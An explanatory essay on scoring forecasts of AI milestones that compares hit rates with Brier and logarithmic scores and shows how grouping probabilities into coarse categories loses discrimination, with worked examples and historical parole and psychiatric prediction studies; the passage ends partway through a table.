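# Scoring forecasts of AI milestones: coarse categories or graded probabilities

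## Milestone forecasts, their scores and the places where categories enter

Forecasts of AI progress predict what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. They come from annual reports, expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. Many concern a *milestone*, which is a stated capability or test result that AI reaches or fails to reach by a stated date, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. After the date has passed, someone gives a *verdict* on whether AI reached the milestone.

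A forecaster can answer with a category ("yes", "unlikely") or a *graded probability*, a number between 0 and 1 of any precision. A scorer can count right and wrong answers or apply a formula to the numbers. Categories are quicker to write and simpler to mark, but they can lose information by treating different forecasts as the same, as a small invented example shows.

### One hit rate, two forecasters

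Ana and Ben each predict "yes" on the same ten AI milestones, and AI systems reach six of them. Both forecasters therefore have a *hit rate* (correct predictions divided by total predictions) of 6/10, regardless of how confident each was.

Behind the yeses stood numbers. Ana had given 0.9 to each of the six milestones that AI reached and 0.6 to each of the four that it missed. Ben had it the other way round, with 0.6 on the six successes and 0.9 on the four failures. He was surest exactly where he was wrong, and the hit rate takes no notice. The *Brier score* does. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

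Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of milestones, pᵢ is the probability given for milestone i, and yᵢ is 1 if AI reached it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Ana scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each milestone AI reached and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 on each one it didn't, for an average of 0.15. Ben scores 0.16 on six milestones and 0.81 on four, for an average of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every milestone a probability of 50%.

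Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) and applied it to forecasts of rain. He added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures above. Because squared probabilities are hard to read at a glance, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1. On their scale, constant 50% forecasts score 50%, Ana scores 61% and Ben scores 35%.

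The *logarithmic score* looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln p if AI reaches the milestone, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Averaged over the ten milestones, Ana scores 0.43 and Ben 1.23, against 0.69 for always saying 50%. Three quarters of Ben's total comes from his four confident errors. A real case shows how heavily the logarithmic rule penalizes such errors. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If we score this as a single milestone, the Brier scores are close, at 0.95 and 0.84, but the logarithmic scores are further apart, at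 3.77 and 2.45.

The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, compared several agencies' forecasts of solar flares. A Korean agency's forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a rival from Trinity College Dublin, but their mean logarithmic score was infinite. The mean is infinite if, and only if, at least one forecast gave probability zero to an outcome that then occurred.

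Both rules are *proper scoring rules*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. Someone who believes p and reports x expects to pay

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

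Only (x − p)² depends on the report, and it is zero when x = p. Under some other natural-looking formulas, reporting p does not minimize the expected penalty. If the penalty were the distance between probability and outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believes 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Brier had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote that a marking scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

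The hit rate also passes the test. It corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a probability on the wrong side of 50% and 0 for one on the right side, which Dimitriadis and colleagues describe as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 0.7 can't improve their expected score by misreporting, but they expect the same score for reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, so they have no incentive to be precise.

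### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* when stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the usual illustration: of the events to which the forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent turn out to happen in the long run. As a formula,

Calibration error = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − fᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the share of successes among all the milestones that got the same probability as milestone i.

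Good forecasting takes more than calibration. A third forecaster, Cleo, has no idea which of the ten milestones AI will reach, but she knows that about six in ten of this kind are reached, so she says 0.6 every time. Six of the ten happened, so her calibration error is zero, and her hit rate is 6/10, like everyone else's. But anyone with a list of past frequencies could have made her forecasts, and her Brier score of 0.24 is considerably worse than Ana's, even though Ana is badly calibrated (none of the milestones she gave 0.6 happened). Cleo's approach is still sensible for someone without skill. Brier recommended that such a forecaster state the base rate rather than predict the most frequent outcome every time. A certain "yes" on all ten would have given her a score of 0.40.

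Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example in which the weather alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, with Brier scores of 0 and 0.25. Foster and Rakesh Vohra had proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. So Foster and Hart split forecasting into two jobs, sorting cases into groups that get the same probability and putting the right number on each group. If it rained on 40% of the days that a forecaster called 70%, an evaluator can correct the number to 40% in retrospect, but this doesn't separate the wet days from the dry ones within the group.

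*Discrimination* is the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. A simple measure is how often a randomly chosen milestone that AI reached was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that it missed, with ties counting as half. Ana always gave the reached milestone the higher probability, Ben never did, and Cleo always gave both the same probability.

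Dimitriadis and colleagues put the two qualities into one equation, which holds for any proper scoring rule:

Mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the observed base rate, here 0.24, and depends only on the milestones. The other two terms require recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies without reversing their order. Miscalibration is how much this adjustment improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the adjusted forecasts score than the constant one. Ana's 0.9s become 1 and her 0.6s become 0, which makes her adjusted forecasts perfect. Ben gave higher probabilities to the milestones that happened less often. Recalibration can't reverse that order, so the best adjustment is to set all ten of his forecasts to 0.6.

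| | Hit rate | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Miscalibration (Brier) | Discrimination (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6/10 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 6/10 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Cleo | 6/10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The ban on reversing matters for Ben. The simpler calibration formula compares each of his labels with how often the milestones given that label happened, so it attributes all 0.42 of his score to the labels, as if he had sorted the milestones perfectly. In a sense he had, but to use his forecasts a reader would have needed to know in advance that his 0.9 meant "no".

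### Three places where bins enter

A *bin* is a category that treats all values in a range as the same, and *coarsening* means replacing a graded value with its bin. Coarsening can happen to the forecast, to the outcome, or on the chart an evaluator draws to compare them.

Categories enter the forecast itself when people answer in words or levels. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, closes with predictions for the following twelve months, written as flat statements. One prediction for 2027 is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research on equal time and compute. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027." None of the statements includes a probability, so readers can't tell a prediction considered 55% likely from one considered 95% likely.

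Readers can also reduce a numerical forecast to right or wrong. An AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three levels went up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the median forecaster as right about cybersecurity and autonomy but as having underestimated the weapons risks. The mean Brier score of the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, even though two correct out of three sounds respectable. In this case readers can calculate the score themselves because Epoch AI published the percentages.

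A verdict sorts outcomes into bins whenever it has fewer possible values than the thing it judges. The State of AI Report marks its past predictions as hits, partials or misses, where a partial got the direction right but failed a specific condition. A threshold similarly divides a continuous measure into two bins. Epoch AI reports that the survey's median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. With that result, a milestone of "at least 40%" would have been marked yes and one of "at least 41%" no. Bins can also be too wide to be informative. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market on the same result, the top bin ran from 30% to 100%. Traders at one point put 89% of the probability in that bin, and a notice on the page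 directed them to a duplicate market with "more appropriate buckets".

A single forecast of 0.7 cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated, so evaluators group similar forecasts into bins and compare each bin's average with how often its events occurred. Brier did this with 85 rain forecasts in five bins. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts in the lowest bin and only 50% of those between 0.8 and 1, so the forecaster had some skill but was badly overconfident. The results depend on where the evaluator divides the bins. If all of Ana's and Ben's milestone forecasts go into one bin from 0.5 to 1, Ana's average is 0.78 and Ben's is 0.72, against a success rate of 0.60, so Ben appears better calibrated. If the evaluator splits that bin at 0.75, the chart shows that Ana's confident forecasts all succeeded and Ben's all failed. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they chart the confidence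 scores of AI classifiers. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a 2022 review which warned that the choice of bins is arbitrary enough to let an analyst "fudge results".

A score can use only what somebody recorded. Binning forecasts on a chart does no lasting harm if the original probabilities are still on file, since anyone can redraw the chart. Miscalibration can also be reduced later if the probabilities were kept. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that recalibrating the stored forecasts of AI bots improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by a small amount, 0.016. But if an outcome was recorded only as a "miss", without the underlying measurement, nobody can later tell whether it was a near miss or a distant one.

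An evaluator also cannot supply probabilities that forecasters did not give. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of an expert panel on AI, objected that the panel's report presented answers about future AI scenarios as probabilities, although the survey had not asked for any and the commenter saw no way to derive them from the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had published the report, changed the wording.

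Suppose a record shows only which bin each case fell into, and an evaluator assigns a probability to each bin in hindsight. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that assigning each bin its observed frequency gives the lowest possible score under every proper scoring rule. If Ana and Ben had filed only their ten yeses, each record would have a single bin with a frequency of 0.6, and its best possible Brier score would be 0.24, the same as Cleo's.

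## What grouping removes from a probability forecast

A fourth forecaster, Dan, is calibrated. On a long list of AI milestones, he gives half of them a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.9, and AI systems go on to reach 60% of the first half and 90% of the second. An editor who wants a simpler scorecard puts the whole list into one bin, "likely", and replaces every forecast with Dan's average, 0.75. The new forecast is still calibrated, because AI systems reach 75% of the list, but Dan's Brier score worsens from 0.165 to 0.1875. The increase of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the distance each forecast moved.

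### The loss is the variance within the bins

The same thing happens with any calibrated forecaster and any set of bins. Take one milestone to which the forecaster gives probability p. Calibration means that AI reaches such milestones with frequency p, so if someone reports m instead, the equation that showed the Brier score to be proper gives an expected penalty of

(m − p)² + p(1 − p)

Reporting p itself would have cost p(1 − p), so the switch from p to m costs (m − p)² on that milestone.

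Now average over all the milestones in the bin. If m is the mean of the bin's forecasts, the average of (m − p)² is by definition their variance. Averaging again over the bins, with each bin weighted by the number of milestones in it, gives the result:

Expected loss from coarsening = average variance of p within the bins

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive this as one case of an identity that covers all proper scoring rules. They study machine classifiers, which compress many facts about a case into a single score, and they call the resulting loss the grouping term. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes this loss as the variation of the true probabilities around their average. The mathematics is the same whether a neural network or an editor does the compressing.

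Grouping worsens the expected score, but luck can hide the loss. When Dan's 0.6 becomes 0.75, the coarse forecast scores better if AI reaches the milestone (0.06 against 0.16), which happens 60% of the time. It scores worse in the other 40% of cases (0.56 against 0.36), and these larger losses outweigh the more frequent gains. On a list of ten milestones, the coarse version could easily score better overall.

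### Equal bins, unequal bins and clusters

Suppose a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The expected Brier score is then the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Values spread evenly over an interval have a variance of the interval's width squared, divided by 12. Each of k equal bins has width 1/k, so the loss from grouping is 1/(12k²).

That is small relative to 1/6, but most of the 1/6 is uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed. A better comparison is with discrimination, the improvement over a constant forecast at the base rate. For a calibrated forecaster, discrimination in Brier terms is the variance of all the forecasts, here 1/12. Grouping keeps the variance between bins but removes the variance within them, so k equal bins lose 1/k² of the discrimination.

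| Equal bins | Expected Brier score | Loss | Share of discrimination lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bins | 0.1667 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1675 | 0.0008 | 1% |
| 7 | 0.1684 | 0.0017 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.1700 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1759 | 0.0093 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0208 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 100% |

Going from two bins to three recovers more of what grouping removes than all further subdivision could. The choice between "likely/unlikely" and "likely/toss-up/unlikely" therefore matters more than the choice between seven levels and a hundred.

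Real forecasts are rarely spread evenly, and when they aren't, the loss depends on where they cluster and where the cuts fall. If a confident forecaster puts half of the milestones between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1, nearly all the variance lies between the two clusters, and a single cut at 0.5 loses only 0.4% of the discrimination. If every forecast instead falls between 0 and 0.1, as might happen with a list of long shots, the same cut separates nothing. The two bins then lose 100% of the discrimination, because all of it came from small differences within that range. The absolute loss is 0.0008 in both cases, which is small because the forecasts within each cluster differ little.

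An odd number of bins can disadvantage forecasters whose probabilities are near the middle of the scale. If all the forecasts lie between 0.4 and 0.6, three equal bins put them all in the middle bin and remove all discrimination, while two bins would keep three quarters of it.

Unequal bins are common in practice. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issued its seasonal temperature probabilities in seven categories, with cuts at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. For evenly spread forecasts, these categories would lose 4% of the discrimination, no better than five equal bins, and two thirds of that loss would come from the wide top category. The cuts make more sense for the Centre's forecasts, which were about which third of the usual range the temperature would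 fall in. A typical probability is then about one third, and forecasts above 0.7 were presumably rare.

The same note measures how much grouping worsens forecasts on real data. The forecasts came from seven climate models and concerned whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, at 56 locations on 88 dates. The 4,928 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19 before binning. Sorting them into a few bins and replacing each forecast with the mean of its bin raised the score by up to 25%. Researchers have run similar tests on human forecasts from geopolitical tournaments.

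### Refinement, and why no proper score rewards coarsening

No proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, gives the editor's binned forecasts a better expected score than the calibrated originals. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) proved this in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, using the idea of *refinement*. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if the first one's forecasts can be randomly scrambled to imitate the second's, in a way that keeps them calibrated. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, compares the scrambling to a noisy channel. Replacing forecasts with their bin means is a channel of this kind with zero noise, since 0.6 and 0.9 both always become 0.75.

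Equivalently, the fine forecaster is at least as refined as the coarse one if the fine forecasts average 0.75 over all the occasions when the coarse forecaster said 0.75, and the same holds for every other value the coarse forecaster uses. Replacing each fine forecast with the mean of its bin meets this condition by construction, but replacing it with the bin's midpoint generally doesn't.

The theorem is that every strictly proper scoring rule gives the more refined forecaster the better expected score, unless the two forecasters match in how often they use each probability. To see why, consider the expected penalty for a fixed report x, plotted against the true probability p. The plot is a straight line, since the expected penalty is p times the penalty for a "yes" plus (1 − p) times the penalty for a "no". Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty at each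 p, so their penalty follows the lower edge of the lines for all possible reports, which is an arch. For the Brier score the arch is p(1 − p), and for the logarithmic score it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Dan's two forecasts are two points on the arch. His average penalty lies halfway along the straight line between them, while the penalty for saying 0.75 throughout lies above it on the arch. The gap is 0.0225 under the Brier rule and 0.063 under the logarithmic rule (0.562 against 0.499). Its size depends on the scoring rule, but it is never negative. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) give the result in another form in *The role of the information set for forecasting*: extra information improves the expected score of an ideal forecast unless the forecast would have been the same without it.

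The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, and its arch is a tent, with two straight sides that meet at 0.5. Because the sides are straight, merging forecasts on the same side of 0.5 doesn't change the expected hit rate. Dan expects to be right on 75% of his milestones both before and after the editor's intervention, so someone who scored the list by hits alone would conclude that the bin had removed nothing. Even the coarsest useful scheme, two bins cut at 0.5, leaves the expected hit rate unchanged, although it removes a quarter of the discrimination from evenly spread forecasts.

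DeGroot adds that someone who can hear only one of two calibrated experts should choose the more refined one, whatever decision the forecast is for. Because this ranking must hold for every decision, many pairs of experts cannot be ranked at all. Dimitriadis and colleagues construct such a pair from evenly spread forecasts. One forecaster keeps the original forecasts below 0.25 and above 0.75 but says 0.5 for everything in between. The other keeps the forecasts between 0.25 and 0.75 but says 0.125 for everything below that range and 0.875 for everything above it. Both are calibrated and coarser than the original, but neither is a coarsening of the other.

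Whether blurring the middle or the ends does more damage depends on the reader's decision and the scoring rule. Blurring the middle is worse for a reader who will act if the probability exceeds 0.6, while blurring the ends is worse for one who will act at 0.1. The loss on the Brier score is four times as large for the blurred middle, 0.0104 against 0.0026, but the losses on the logarithmic score are much closer, 0.021 and 0.014. Comparisons between two coarse forecasters can even reverse from one rule to another. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated sequences where one does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on a different proper score.

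### Low probabilities

Grouping forecasts into bins generally loses more discrimination under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score. For evenly spread forecasts, two, three and seven equal bins lose 32%, 16% and 4% of the discrimination under the logarithmic score, compared with 25%, 11% and 2% under the Brier score. Most of the difference comes from forecasts near 0 and 1.

Take a milestone with a true probability of 0.1% which goes into a bin labelled 5%. The Brier cost is (0.05 − 0.001)² = 0.0024. The logarithmic cost is

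0.001 × ln(0.001/0.05) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.95) ≈ 0.046 nats

where a nat is the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms. A move of the same size in the middle of the scale, from 0.5 to 0.549, also costs 0.0024 in Brier terms but only 0.005 nats. The Brier cost depends on the distance between the two probabilities and on nothing else, while a given distance costs more on the logarithmic score when it lies close to an edge.

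Dimitriadis and colleagues explain the difference by breaking any proper score down into simple yes-or-no decisions, each made by someone who acts if the probability exceeds a certain threshold. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score weights a threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. Choosing between the scores therefore partly means choosing how much weight to give different decision-makers. A planner who takes precautions against anything with a chance above 1% needs to know whether a forecast is 0.1% or 5%, while one who acts only above 50% does not.

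For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Their logarithmic scores were 3.77 and 2.45, where lower is better. If both groups had instead chosen a "0 to 10%" category, and a scorer had treated it as 5%, both would have scored 3.00, and the scores would not have shown that the experts were less wrong.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses an example to show how little the Brier score rewards skill at forecasting rare events. Of 100 questions, 50 are coin flips and 50 concern events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but improves the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, does better overall, with a score of about 0.10 (lower is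 better).

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) says that the score cannot be trusted to choose between forecasts. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than one of 25% because it is closer, yet Jewson regards the 0% as a failure and the 25% as a reasonable attempt. His objection is persuasive when someone might risk a great deal on an event being called "impossible". But it rests on a judgement about which errors matter, and not everyone shares it. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote an economist who found the logarithmic score's infinite penalties "unacceptable". Labelling the lowest bin "5%" instead of "0%" avoids an infinite logarithmic penalty if one of its milestones comes true.

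### When rounding improves the score

Everything so far has assumed calibration. Without it, rounding can help. Suppose Eve assigns a probability of 0.99 to half of her milestones and 0.81 to the other half, and AI reaches 90% of the milestones in each half. Rounding all her forecasts to 0.9 improves her Brier score from 0.0981 to 0.09.

Eve's gain came from recalibration, not from the bin. She could have kept her two groups apart, relabelled both as 0.9, and gained exactly as much. Merging the groups afterwards did no harm only because AI reached the same share of milestones in each, so her distinction between them carried no information.

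Change the outcomes a little and the two effects come apart. Let AI reach 95% of the milestones that Eve gave 0.99 and 85% of those that she gave 0.81. Each label is now off by 0.04, and correcting them would improve her score by 0.0016. Merging the two corrected groups at 0.9 would then worsen it by 0.05² = 0.0025. An editor who rounds everything to 0.9 in one go does both at once and makes the score worse by 0.0009. In general,

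Change in Brier score = variance of true frequencies within bins + squared error of new labels − squared error of old labels

where each term is an average over the milestones. The first term is the coarsening proper and can't be negative. Any improvement has to come from the labels, and forecasters who want better labels can have them without merging anything.

Stephenson and colleagues offer a version that an evaluator can compute from a record of forecasts and outcomes, without knowing the true frequencies. Replacing forecasts with their bin means adds twice the within-bin covariance between forecasts and outcomes to the Brier score and subtracts the within-bin variance of the forecasts. For calibrated forecasts the covariance equals the variance, so the formula reduces to the original result. If forecasts within a bin that are 10 points higher go with success rates less than 5 points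 higher, the bin mean will score better than the forecasts did.

The test gives opposite results for Ana and Ben from the earlier example. Putting each person's ten forecasts into a single bin and replacing them with their mean worsens Ana's Brier score from 0.15 to 0.27 and improves Ben's from 0.42 to 0.25. Grouping helps Ben because it removes distinctions that pointed the wrong way.

Errors in recording outcomes can produce a similar gain at the extremes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that if a constant share of recorded outcomes are wrong, "clamping" the forecasts (moving any that lie beyond a chosen limit back to it) can get a better logarithmic score than reporting the true probability. Suppose that 1% of reached milestones are recorded as unreached, and 1% of unreached ones as reached. Milestones with a true chance of 0.1% will then be recorded as reached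 about 1.1% of the time, so a forecast of 1.1% scores best. Clamping is recalibration here too, because it adjusts the forecasts to the error rate of whoever judges the outcomes.

### Midpoint, mean and observed frequency

Scoring a bin requires assigning it a number, and there are at least three options: the midpoint of its range, the mean of the forecasts in it, and the share of its milestones that AI reached. People often use these interchangeably. They agree in the long run if the forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread across the bin, but otherwise they can differ by a lot.

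Suppose a bin runs from 0.8 to 1 and every forecast in it is a well-calibrated 0.97. Grouping these forecasts loses nothing, because they are all the same, but labelling the bin with its midpoint of 0.9 raises the expected squared error by 0.07² = 0.0049. That is more than the increase from using five equal bins for a forecaster whose probabilities are evenly spread. The 5% label for a 0.1% milestone may be the same kind of error. If every forecast in the bin from 0 to 10% were 0.1%, a better label would remove all of the added error. If half were 0.1% and half were 9.9%, 5% would be the right label, and no relabelling could recover the difference between the two halves.

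The observed frequency is the best label for a bin in hindsight, but nobody knows it when the forecast is made. Foster and Hart show in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can instead report, each time a bin comes up, how often its earlier events happened. Over a long sequence, this gives nearly all the benefit of correcting the labels at the end, and the proof doesn't assume that the world is stable. But in annual AI predictions a bin may gain only two or three cases a year, so a long sequence would take many years to build up. With so few cases the hindsight frequency is also misleading, because a bin that holds a single milestone has a frequency of exactly 0 or 1 and therefore a perfect score.

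Some schemes allow only certain labels, such as multiples of 10%. For these schemes, DeGroot and Fienberg relabel each group of forecasts with the permitted value that has the best expected score, given how often the group's events happen. They call the resulting forecasts "almost well-calibrated" and prove that they score better than the original forecasts unless the original labels were already the best permitted ones.

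### Why a calibration check misses the loss

Dan's editor produced a forecast of 75% for a list of milestones, and AI reached 75% of them, so the coarse scorecard is perfectly calibrated. The same is true of any calibrated forecaster, because the mean of a bin of calibrated forecasts is always calibrated, however wide the bin.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a starker example. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 10% chance, and the forecaster says 50% for all of them. The calibration error is zero, but grouping has raised the Brier score from a possible 0.09 to 0.25. The 0.16 difference is all of the discrimination that was possible.

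A calibration check can rank the worse forecaster higher. To their example of alternating days of rain and sun, Foster and Hart add a forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. This forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but is underconfident, and gets a better Brier score (0.06) than one who says 50% every day (0.25). Calibration error alone reverses the ranking, with 0.06 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns of the same reversal in tests of AI forecasters. On a set of questions about mostly unlikely events, a model that repeats the base rate can look better calibrated than one that tries to answer each question.

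If the original probabilities are available, the loss from grouping can be measured as the difference between their score and the score of the grouped forecasts on the same milestones, using a proper scoring rule. The grouped score is not enough on its own. A constant forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether each milestone really had an even chance or someone merged the 90% cases with the 10% cases, and nothing else in the grouped record distinguishes the two.

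Recalibration doesn't help here either, because giving a bin a new label can't separate the forecasts merged in it. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) repeats the advice to "train a new model". That works for a classifier, because the data it compressed are still available to train a better one. There is no equivalent for a panel that ticked "unlikely" in 2022. Its members could be asked today what number they had in mind, but knowing what happened could bias their answers.

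Other information can sometimes show that a bin was too wide. If AI reached 90% of the "likely" milestones in mathematics but only 60% of those in robotics, then the bin mixed cases with different chances. The variance between the two subgroups is a lower bound on what grouping removed. A second forecaster's predictions can also show that a bin was too wide. DeGroot describes two calibrated experts who each say only 25% or 75%, but each has information the other lacks, and anyone who hears both forecasts knows the outcome for certain.

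Neither remedy recovers the forecaster's own judgement. Dan's record might later show that mathematics milestones deserved 0.9 and robotics milestones 0.6, but it could not show whether Dan knew that in advance, which is what a score is supposed to measure.

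## Counselling and clinical studies that scored predictions by category

From 1928 on, psychologists and sociologists scored predictions by category in studies comparing two ways of predicting what would become of parolees, patients and students. In one, an expert studies the case and forms an opinion. In the other, someone puts facts about the case into a formula or looks them up in a table. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) call these the clinical and the mechanical method. A method is mechanical if two people who apply it to the same facts must get the same prediction.

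The experts in these studies often answered in a handful of categories, sometimes with the option of not answering, and researchers had to compare those answers with the much finer output of formulas, though nobody designed the studies to compare categories with probabilities. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates the main ground rules that the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed for such comparisons in 1954. Both methods should work from the same data, and the formula should not benefit from chance patterns in the cases used to fit it. Neither rule covers how finely each method records its predictions.

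### Parolees, and the cases the psychiatrists left open

In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons. Burgess had 21 facts about each man, such as his crime, his sentence, his age and his previous offences. He counted how many of them experts considered favourable, without weighting any fact more than another. Prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. (Grove and Meehl mention three psychiatrists, while Meehl's 1954 book gives results for two.)

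A table that Schuessler reprints from Burgess shows how 1,000 of the men fared:

| Favourable factors | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

These are, in effect, nine graded probabilities. Giving each man his group's rate would produce a Brier score of 0.158, compared with 0.204 for giving every man the overall rate of 28.5%. The difference, 0.046, is the table's discrimination. It is slightly too high because the rates were calculated from the same men they are scored on.

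The comparison with the psychiatrists used only two categories, success and failure. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's account of the results. The two psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Burgess's method. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for Burgess's method.

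Both figures for Burgess's method probably come from cutting the table at a violation rate of 50%, which reproduces them to within a percentage point. The 110 men with six or fewer favourable factors then count as predicted failures, and 76 of them (69%) violated parole. The other 890 count as predicted successes, and 681 of them (76.5%) did not violate parole.

That cut removes more than half of the table's discrimination, which falls from 0.046 to 0.020. A man with 14 favourable factors and a 2% chance of violating parole gets the same prediction of "success" as a man with eight factors and a 44% chance. Cutting between nine and ten factors would have kept the discrimination at 0.033, but anyone choosing between the two cuts by hit rate would reject it. The overall hit rate would have fallen from 75.7% to 72.2%, because most of the men with seven to nine factors kept to their parole.

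The psychiatrists also had a "doubtful" category, and Meehl could not tell from Burgess's report how many cases they had put in it. Their hit rates therefore cover only the men they felt able to judge, while those for Burgess's method cover everyone. If Burgess had also classed as doubtful the 287 men with seven to nine factors, whose chances were closest to even, his hit rate for predictions of success would have risen from 76% to 86%, higher than either psychiatrist's. His overall hit rate would have risen from 76% to 84%, though he would have known nothing more about the men. The psychiatrists did better than his method only in predicting success, and that advantage could have come entirely from the cases they skipped.

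Leaving out the doubtful cases may also have discarded some of what the psychiatrists knew. Of the men that the first psychiatrist expected to succeed, 15% failed, and of those he expected to fail, 30% did. If his cases had the same overall failure rate as the men in the table, 28.5%, then either he predicted failure for at least nine in ten of the men he didn't call doubtful, which seems unlikely, or his doubtful cases failed more often than average. Suppose he called half of the men successes, a fifth failures and the rest doubtful. About 50% of the doubtful men would then have failed, which would make "doubtful" a better warning than "failure". A scorer who treated "doubtful" as a third category with its own probability could have given him credit for that.

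Burgess's full table also separates minor from major violations. Among men with ten favourable factors, 19% committed minor violations and 15% major ones, while in the lowest group the figures were 12% and 64%. Counting both kinds as "failure" may suit a parole board that only has to decide whether to release someone, but it hides that the men with the fewest favourable factors failed more seriously as well as more often.

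### Psychiatric patients and a five-step outcome

Wittman (1941) tried to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale combined 30 ratings from the patient's history and psychiatric examination. Some were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were matters of interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. She set the weights by judgement, on the basis of earlier studies. The hospital's psychiatrists rated each patient's prognosis before treatment, and a staff meeting afterwards sorted the results into five steps. Grove and Meehl took these hit rates from a graph in her paper:

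| Outcome | Psychiatrists | Scale | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
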